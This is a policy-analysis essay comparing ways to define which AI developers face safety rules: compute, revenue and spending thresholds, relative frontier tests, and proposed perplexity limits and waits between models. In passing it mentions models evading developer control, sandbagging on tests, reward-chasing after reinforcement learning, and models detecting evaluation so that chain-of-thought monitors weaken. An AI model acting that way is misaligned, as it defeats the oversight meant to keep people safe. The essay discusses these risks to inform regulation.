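The following three companies are hypothetical. A laboratory earns $3 billion a year from AI and spends $2.5 billion a year on research, but its methods are so efficient that its largest model took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. A start-up has no revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year of its investors' money on research, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A retailer with $80 billion in annual sales has trained one general-purpose model, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for $200 million. It has also spent $300 million in each of the last three years on narrower systems that forecast demand and recommend products.

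| Formula | Efficient laboratory | Start-up | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Basic duties | Middle tier |

Only the retailer has full duties under SB 53, and it is probably the least important of the three for the future of AI. SB 53 counts all of a group's revenue, including grocery sales. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, and the retailer's $500 million of AI spending this year is half of what the research test requires.

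The retailer is in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier because the bill counts money spent on developing any kind of artificial intelligence, which it defines using a broad federal statute of 2020. Spending on forecasting and recommendation systems brings the retailer's three-year total to $1.1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would exclude these systems because they weren't built to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

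The start-up shows the weakness of a revenue test. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticized an earlier draft of the House bill for relying on revenue alone, which would have let a rich laboratory without sales train frontier models with no obligations. It credits the new bill with solving this problem, but the solution is only partial because the middle tier still requires more than $50 million in revenue. The start-up would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit while its revenue was below that threshold. It could stay below that threshold for years if it kept its model for its own research, and the risks of internal use do not depend on sales.

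The efficient laboratory falls outside the FRONTIER Act entirely, and the regulator could not bring it in, because the bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the bill does not permit. Anthropic's yearly review has no such restriction.

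All three companies have a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the AI Act would presume that each of those models poses systemic risk. Among the American formulas, those that rely most on research spending come closest to identifying the companies trying to build the most capable models. They would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model for $100 million.

### Affiliates and companies near the line

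A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Three sister companies that each spent $400 million, for example, would together exceed $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to a single "individual or entity", but they point out that American courts and regulators already have ways to deal with such schemes. Banking regulators test for common control, and labour law can treat several companies as one integrated enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

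The FRONTIER Act adds up the figures for a developer and its affiliates, but it defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", such as a holding company between a parent and its laboratory. Read literally, this definition leaves out the simplest case, a parent that owns its laboratory directly. Ball's draft of a federal statute covers both direct and indirect control. A court might well read the House bill to do the same, and its sponsors could fix the wording in committee.

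Partnerships are harder to cover with a threshold based on company spending. If a cloud company supplies a laboratory with cheap computing and owns a minority stake without control, the two are not affiliates under a control test. The laboratory may use several billion dollars' worth of chips while its own accounts show much lower spending. A compute threshold would count every operation in the laboratory's training run, regardless of who paid for the chips.

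A revenue threshold also gives a company a reason to delay sales. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer on track to earn $505 million in 2026 could move $10 million of sales from December to January, finish the year at $495 million, and stay out of the large class for all of 2027. The FRONTIER Act recalculates its 36-month totals on the first day of every month, so a similar delay would gain a developer only about a month. Few fast-growing companies would permanently turn customers away just to avoid publishing a safety framework. The temptation would be greater near the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which adds continuing outside assessment of the company's models and internal practices.

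A spending threshold could discourage safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on the security and evaluation of AI, so a developer just below $1 billion could cross the threshold by testing its models more thoroughly. Excluding that money would encourage developers to label ordinary research as evaluation. Counting it is probably the lesser problem, because safety spending is unlikely to determine whether a company is covered.

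A start-up may also reach these thresholds sooner than the dollar amounts suggest. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup" with $500 million in annual revenue. But WIRED pointed out that a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars in capital, and that a handful of start-ups could arguably meet the thresholds.

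### When the government may stop a model

The tests described so far determine who has duties, but the AEGIS draft also has a second threshold for when the government may intervene. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, describes it as a test of harm. The government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

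California and New York use similar figures to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for. In the AEGIS draft, the figures limit what the government may do, and the word "imminent" may limit it more. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model would give an amateur real help in making a dangerous virus, but there is no sign that anyone is trying. The possible death toll is far above 50, yet a judge might not consider the risk imminent. Anthropic's June framework offered broader options. Under one, an agency could seek to block further models if an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" or if the developer had not completed the required evaluation.

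The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce act before a judge does. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court. This power would cover every frontier developer, including the start-up with no revenue. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the House bill.

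Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly told the draft's critics that it did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He wrote that it was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment. He also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws so that states would clearly keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. The blogger Zvi quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that a draft bill shows what a company is asking for, and that this one is too weak to justify overriding the states.

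The dispute over state law also affects who is covered. For example, SB 53 requires a laboratory to publish transparency reports if it has a model trained using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million in sales and $200 million in research spending. Anthropic's formula would not cover that laboratory, so a federal law that used the formula and displaced state disclosure rules could leave it with no duty to publish them. The FRONTIER Act would also displace those rules, but its lowest tier would impose similar basic duties on the laboratory.

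### An order against two models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models without using a general threshold. The Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government imposed the restrictions under export controls and lifted them on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day.

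An order that names models takes effect quickly, and nobody has to estimate training compute or add up a group's revenue. But it does not cover a rival's equally capable model. Without published criteria, the rival cannot tell whether its model might be next, and the named company cannot tell what it must change. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule because the order applied only to its models, but the rule would also protect its competitors.

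Neither bill is certain to prevent a similar order. Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would need a judge's approval to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June order formally limited who could use the models and relied on export controls. Officials could argue that such a limit is not a suspension, or that they are acting on other national-security grounds. If a court agreed, the government could again take a company's models offline without meeting either bill's test of harm.

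## The case for measuring capability or distance from the leaders

Lawmakers base thresholds on computing or revenue because both are fairly easy to measure, but they worry that some models could help people make weapons or attack computer systems. Some proposals would therefore base coverage on direct tests for dangerous abilities. Others would cover any model close to the most advanced ones, on the grounds that nobody yet knows what models that advanced can do.

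The policy analysts Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, point out that a law that applies above a fixed level of danger will eventually cover models far behind the leaders, because abilities that were once rare become common, whereas a law that applies only near the cutting edge will stop covering those models as the leaders advance. Toner and Fist thought a definition that moves with the leaders was more feasible. Governments knew little about where the most advanced models were heading, and this definition would direct reporting duties at those models.

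The largest developers already use capability levels in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define abilities that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. But each company chooses its own levels and can revise them.

### What the California report concluded

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on AI policy. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and sorts thresholds into four families.

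| What the threshold measures | Example | When the answer is known | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Generic size tests seem undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Should not be used alone |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Promising, if the tests are trustworthy |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

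They mainly advise choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it should use models' scores on tests of the relevant abilities. If it is worried about wide dependence on a model, it can count users, as the EU does for online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million a month.

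Practical limits may force a compromise, because developers need to know early enough whether a rule covers them, and outsiders should be able to check. A rule about how to choose training data is of little use if a developer learns only after release that it applied. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning that hardly anyone may comply if companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Capability is easier for outsiders to check than training compute, because they can rerun a test on a released model, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's chips.

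The objection to generic size tests is that they miss important AI companies and catch unimportant ones. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built very influential models, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A huge company in another industry could exceed the same threshold while only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger largely avoids this problem because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI research.

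Bommasani and colleagues reject compute as the only measure for several reasons. Language models and models for other kinds of data use vastly different amounts of it, and better algorithms quickly make any fixed number out of date. The total also doesn't measure how a company distributes its model or how many people use it. Developers are shifting compute from training to inference, the work a finished model does to answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves inference out. If legislators use a compute line at all, the report suggests it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter, the role Heim and Koessler also gave it.

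California's legislature passed SB 53 about three months later. Its revenue test helps spare start-ups, but the law doesn't cover a model trained with less compute than the threshold, even if there is evidence that the model has dangerous abilities.

### Europe's comparison with the leaders

The central test in the EU's AI Act is already relative, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the heavier duties apply only if a model has such capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

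A model's compute total stays the same while the leaders move ahead, so the Act's presumption at 10^25 operations may become easier to rebut as the model ages. Meta could argue, for example, that Llama 3.1 405B no longer matches the best models.

The Act does not say how close a match must be. Read strictly, Article 3(64) covers only the few models level with the best, which Toner and Fist call a "thin" frontier. A "thicker" frontier would include some models slightly behind. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The drafters of its safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

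*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests how to measure whether a model matches the most advanced ones. It would combine tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and programming into one score, weighting each test statistically by how models' scores vary together. A chosen reference model would set the threshold. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, would add tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but says these are still in development.

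General tests may miss a specialised model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, because it could help with some steps towards making a biological weapon. ESM3 took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, which is disputable. President Biden's 2023 order avoided that question by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

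The EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that should be designated. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members and that its work includes classifying models. The panel first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission.

### A line that follows the largest run

A compute threshold can also be relative. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover models within a set distance of the largest training run so far. Suppose a law covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. If the largest run used 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If another company then trains a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25.

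| Model | Training compute | Before the new run | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leader | 5 × 10^26 | Does not exist | Covered |
| Model A, the old leader | 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Model B | 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| Model C | 4 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
| Model D | 1.2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
| Model E | 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |

C and D are no longer covered, although neither has changed, and anyone who could misuse C before the new run can still do so. An absolute threshold of 10^25 would keep both covered.

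The rule also makes each company's duties depend on the leader's compute total, which the leader may not publish. If the regulator's figure for the largest run could be wrong by 30 percent, the margin the European Commission allows, the correct line could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^25. The regulator then couldn't be sure which side of the line B and C fall on.

With a threshold based on distance from the leaders, the number of newly covered models stays roughly steady each year in Kumar and Manning's forecast, which would help a small regulator. Some supporters of absolute lines want a similar result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, says the 10^26 line should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

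Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the leaders. For biological weapons, the absolute level probably matters more, since a virus is just as deadly when better models exist. In cybersecurity, relative position may matter too, because an older model is less useful to an attacker if defenders have already used newer models to fix the flaws it can find.

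A law could measure the distance in time instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The paper uses this definition to discuss which companies should undergo outside audits, and acknowledges that it depends on the pace of progress. If the best score rises from 50 to 80 in a year, a model needs at least 50 to count as frontier, but if the best score rises only from 78 to 80, a model needs at least 78. A slowdown could therefore leave very few systems covered, even though the others would be no safer than before.

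### Who would keep the definition current

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI standards body, define frontier AI. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Maldonado argues that compute thresholds burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones made with methods that use less compute.

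The proposal would base the definition on dangerous abilities but also limit the category to a relatively small number of models at the current frontier. These aims would conflict if, for example, fifty models could help someone make a weapon, because a definition based on danger would have to include all fifty. CAISI would need to know which aim takes priority.

It would also need clear authority from Congress. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) overstates the ruling when it claims that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies.

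Even with that authority, updates could be slow. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates that US agencies take from six months to more than four years to issue a rule, though minor changes may go faster. An agency that cites a technical standard in its regulations must specify one version, so if the Commerce Department wrote CAISI's definition into a regulation, CAISI's later revisions would not change the regulation. Congress could solve this by writing the statute to include future versions, as it did when it tied the definition of "drug" to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work that its publisher keeps revising.

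CAISI might have to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as the number. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and the government had to revise the speed threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

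### Late results, weak tests and released models

A capability test needs a trained model, so its result comes too late to determine how the developer must train the model or protect it during training. A law could still impose duties between training and release, but the developer may already be using the model internally by then. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 tried to solve this by using expected performance. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model had in 2024. The required performance would have stayed fixed, while the compute needed to reach it would have fallen as algorithms improved. Legislators later replaced this clause, which had widened the definition, with the $100 million cost test, which narrowed it.

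Forecasts can be wrong, so a developer might not know whether such a clause applied to its model. A relative compute line is easier to plan for. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set it at the start of each quarter, using the largest model that existed then. The size of the largest run so far can only increase, so the line never falls, and a company that plans a run below it will not be covered because of someone else's model. It is harder for a company to predict its own model's test scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically expert regulators quickly exempt developers that a threshold catches by mistake.

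Tests also stop showing which model is ahead once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, and the regulator then needs harder questions. A developer near the threshold could train its model to do badly on a known test, or not look for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. Outside testers with unpublished questions would make cheating harder. Developers may also try to evade compute thresholds, which Toner and Fist compare to the $10,000 reporting limit for financial transactions. That limit led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

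Models C and D are a more serious problem for a purely relative line. *Legal Considerations* suggests that some models could leave the frontier category because regulators have come to understand them. American chemicals law similarly applies stricter rules to substances that are not yet on the government's list. But officials who study C may learn that it can help an amateur produce a virus, which would be a reason to keep its safeguards however far ahead the leaders have moved.

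Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could have several thresholds and cover any system that crosses at least one. One threshold could depend on general capability and others on particular dangers. In the example, developers would have to report and test new models above 5 × 10^25 operations, while C would keep its safeguards for as long as it exceeded a fixed limit for biological risk. D could leave the law's scope if tests found nothing dangerous. The regulator would have to keep track of a growing number of older models, including some that their developers have lost interest in.

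## The case for a shared limit among leading developers

A developer that crosses one of today's legal thresholds takes on duties but may continue developing AI. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed stricter rules that would limit how fast or how far the strongest developers may advance their AI. They want these limits to apply to the leading companies at the same time, because a company that slows down alone loses its lead to competitors that do not.

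In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

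Suppose Company A is six weeks ahead of Company B, and both would like 13 more weeks for safety work. If only A takes the 13 weeks, it ends up seven weeks behind. If both take them, A keeps its six-week lead and both get the safety work done. But if B takes them and A secretly does not, A's lead grows to 19 weeks, so each company has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

A few leading companies can agree on a limit more easily than the whole world can, just as great powers have sometimes limited arms only among themselves. The limit fails, though, if a company outside the group is close enough to overtake its members.

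### Who would be in the group

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), listed internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee among its terms. None of those terms limits how capable a model may be, and the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to build on the accord. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), quotes him as saying that the signatories agreed to establish safety standards and that talks about a common measure of progress could further that goal.

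The signatories are publicly known, but they don't closely match the set of frontier developers. Nvidia signed, though it mainly sells chips. Microsoft did not sign, yet in November its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, published a test result for a new Microsoft model that he placed "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Zvi reports.

Amodei wants Congress to define the group by law. His rules would cover companies with models at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News, and a government agency would set the capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no figures for them. The agency would therefore have to decide how far behind the most advanced models the frontier extends, a question Toner and Fist raised.

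In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addresses frontier developers without listing them or defining who counts as one. His plan would cover only developers that made the commitment, so one that declined would stay outside, however strong its models. A developer well short of the limit could join and give up almost nothing, since the limit would not yet affect it.

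All six signatories of the accord are American, and a US statute would have little effect on a laboratory that trains its models in China. In his September essay, Amodei proposed dealing with this problem separately, through safety talks between the two governments while the United States kept its export controls.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

Pachocki published his essay on November 22, 2026. He proposes to measure progress by log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss that defenders of compute thresholds use in their scaling laws. To calculate it, a tester gives the model real text and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

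log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. If that probability is 50 percent, the loss on the word is 0.69. At 25 percent the loss is 1.39, and at 100 percent it is 0.

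OpenAI tested its models on internal code that it had kept out of training. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. The descriptions come from the Free Press Journal's summary of Pachocki's account.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
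| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to resolve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | More new abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and his case for a limit rests partly on this. People can test only for abilities they have thought of, whereas a limit on prediction would stop a developer before it reached a level where surprises are likely. He also argues, in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that the measure works no matter how much of the research is done by AI.

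A limit on loss also reflects algorithmic improvements that a compute threshold misses. If a better algorithm produces a stronger base model with the same compute, the loss falls but the number of operations stays the same. This matters more now that, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations each. Developers can also track the loss during training and stop before it reaches the limit, whereas capability tests usually have to wait for a trained model.

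Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The first limit would come with a description of what developers must achieve to pass it, and further limits would follow. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects these monitors and other methods to work less well as models get better at detecting when they are being tested.

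He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out. Which companies have to stop would depend on the limit. Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. If the companies set a limit of 0.80, Microsoft would have to stop just short of it, while OpenAI already has models below it. At 0.70, both could continue for now.

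They might not be able to for long. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

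A common limit also needs a common scale, but loss per token depends on how each company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 5 percent to the same phrase, giving each a total loss of 3.0. If one model's tokeniser splits the phrase into three tokens and the other's into four, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Only the second model would cross a limit of 0.80, even though both predict the phrase equally well. Suleyman suggests dividing by the text's length in bytes instead, since that length is the same for both models. Microsoft did not have this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

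Companies would still have to agree on the test text. OpenAI tests on its own code, so a company that trains more on other material could look weaker than it is.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published his company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it would make a poor limit by itself, because it does not register the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the numbers:

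| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Claude models had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Zvi sees the same pattern at OpenAI, whose loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

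Kaplan also worries that developers who reached the limit could put their effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its makers did not intend. He adds that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have tended to do better on its automated test for misaligned behaviour. The small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. If pretraining does make models safer, limiting it could be harmful. But these are one company's scores for a handful of its own models, and Kaplan concedes that they are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

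Pachocki had already listed the first problem among his measure's weaknesses, noting that reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering perplexity. He wanted limits based on "other measurements" as well. Kaplan's table is therefore strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but it does not rule out one that combines loss with tests of the finished model.

The two still disagree about where new dangers are most likely to come from. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came after pretraining, which supports Kaplan's view. The 2026 figures fit Pachocki's view better, since loss fell quickly in the year his models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Zvi cautions that many other things improved at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the breakthroughs.

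Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability indexes for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and external auditors inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

### A wait before the next model

Four days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had included the same idea among its principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. They could use it for safety work in the meantime, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. The wait would give researchers time to study each model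 before it helps improve the next generation.

He would also let the government block a model that reaches a given level of capability without safeguards to match. According to Diario TI, he prefers this to a cap on computing. His other principles are risk assessments, compulsory testing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees.

Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI quotes Amodei as calling the delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects have continued, so the delay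 should set the next model back by less than the full six weeks.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, and developers could raise this limit as safety methods improve. To move up a level, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against that level's risks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing, and that OpenAI promised to keep publishing its perplexity scores. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier laboratories to promise the same.

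Amodei and OpenAI agree that leading developers should slow down together. Amodei asks Congress for rules that would compel them to do so. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman give no number or date for the limit, name no body to enforce it, and do not explain what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Promises that depend on a rival

Both companies had already mentioned competitors in their own safety policies. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

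The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

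Anthropic's condition depends on the size of its lead, and OpenAI's on how careful another developer has been. Each company chooses which competitor to consider and judges for itself whether the condition is met. The evidence it needs is mostly private. Anthropic's new charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and 凤凰网 reports that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best public model. An OpenAI estimate based on Anthropic's public models would have been badly out of date, and Anthropic would find it just as hard to judge OpenAI.

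Public rankings would not be a stable way to tell which company is ahead, either. If the lead changes hands about every seven weeks, a company's promise to pause only while ahead could lapse in the middle of the pause.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the rival prevents it from copying the worst behaviour in the industry, but the requirement offers less protection if every company adopts it. Suppose five companies have excellent security and one of them abandons most of it. Each of the other four could then reduce its own security to slightly above that company's level and still comply.

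An outside body could judge both kinds of condition better, because it could see unreleased models and compare safeguards under confidentiality. The developers would have to agree beforehand on which rivals it should watch. If the condition covered every company in the world, a single obscure laboratory could release everyone else from their promises, but if it covered only the signatories, they would stay bound even while an outsider overtook them.

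### How long a six-month lead would last

Whether a group can afford to ignore an outsider depends on its lead and on how much each wait costs. Assume that the covered companies are 180 days ahead of their nearest uncovered rival, and that the rival keeps its usual pace and learns nothing from them. During a wait, the covered companies can still do research with their older models. If the new model would have made the work *s* times as fast, then:

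time lost per wait = length of wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 2, for example, 60 days of work with the old model would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the company loses 30 days. If it stops all work on the successor, it loses the full 60.

| Effect of each wait | Days lost, 60-day wait | Waits until the lead is gone | Days lost, 90-day wait | Waits until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
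| All work on the successor stops | 60 | 3 | 90 | 2 |
| New model would have doubled research speed | 30 | 6 | 45 | 4 |
| New model would have added 25 percent | 12 | 15 | 18 | 10 |

With 60-day waits, a company that brought out three such models a year would lose its lead within a year in the worst case, or after two years if each model would have doubled the speed of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because of AI's help. That gain came over several models, which suggests that a single model currently speeds up research by less than a factor of two. That effect could grow, however, and the wait would set a company back most in the situation that worries Amodei most. If a new model would make research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would set the company back 54 days.

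The same formula explains why Anthropic could try a 14-day wait on its own. Even if the new model would have doubled the company's speed, the wait sets it back only a week. With the same speedup, a 90-day wait would set it back 45 days, close to the median stay at the top of the Epoch index.

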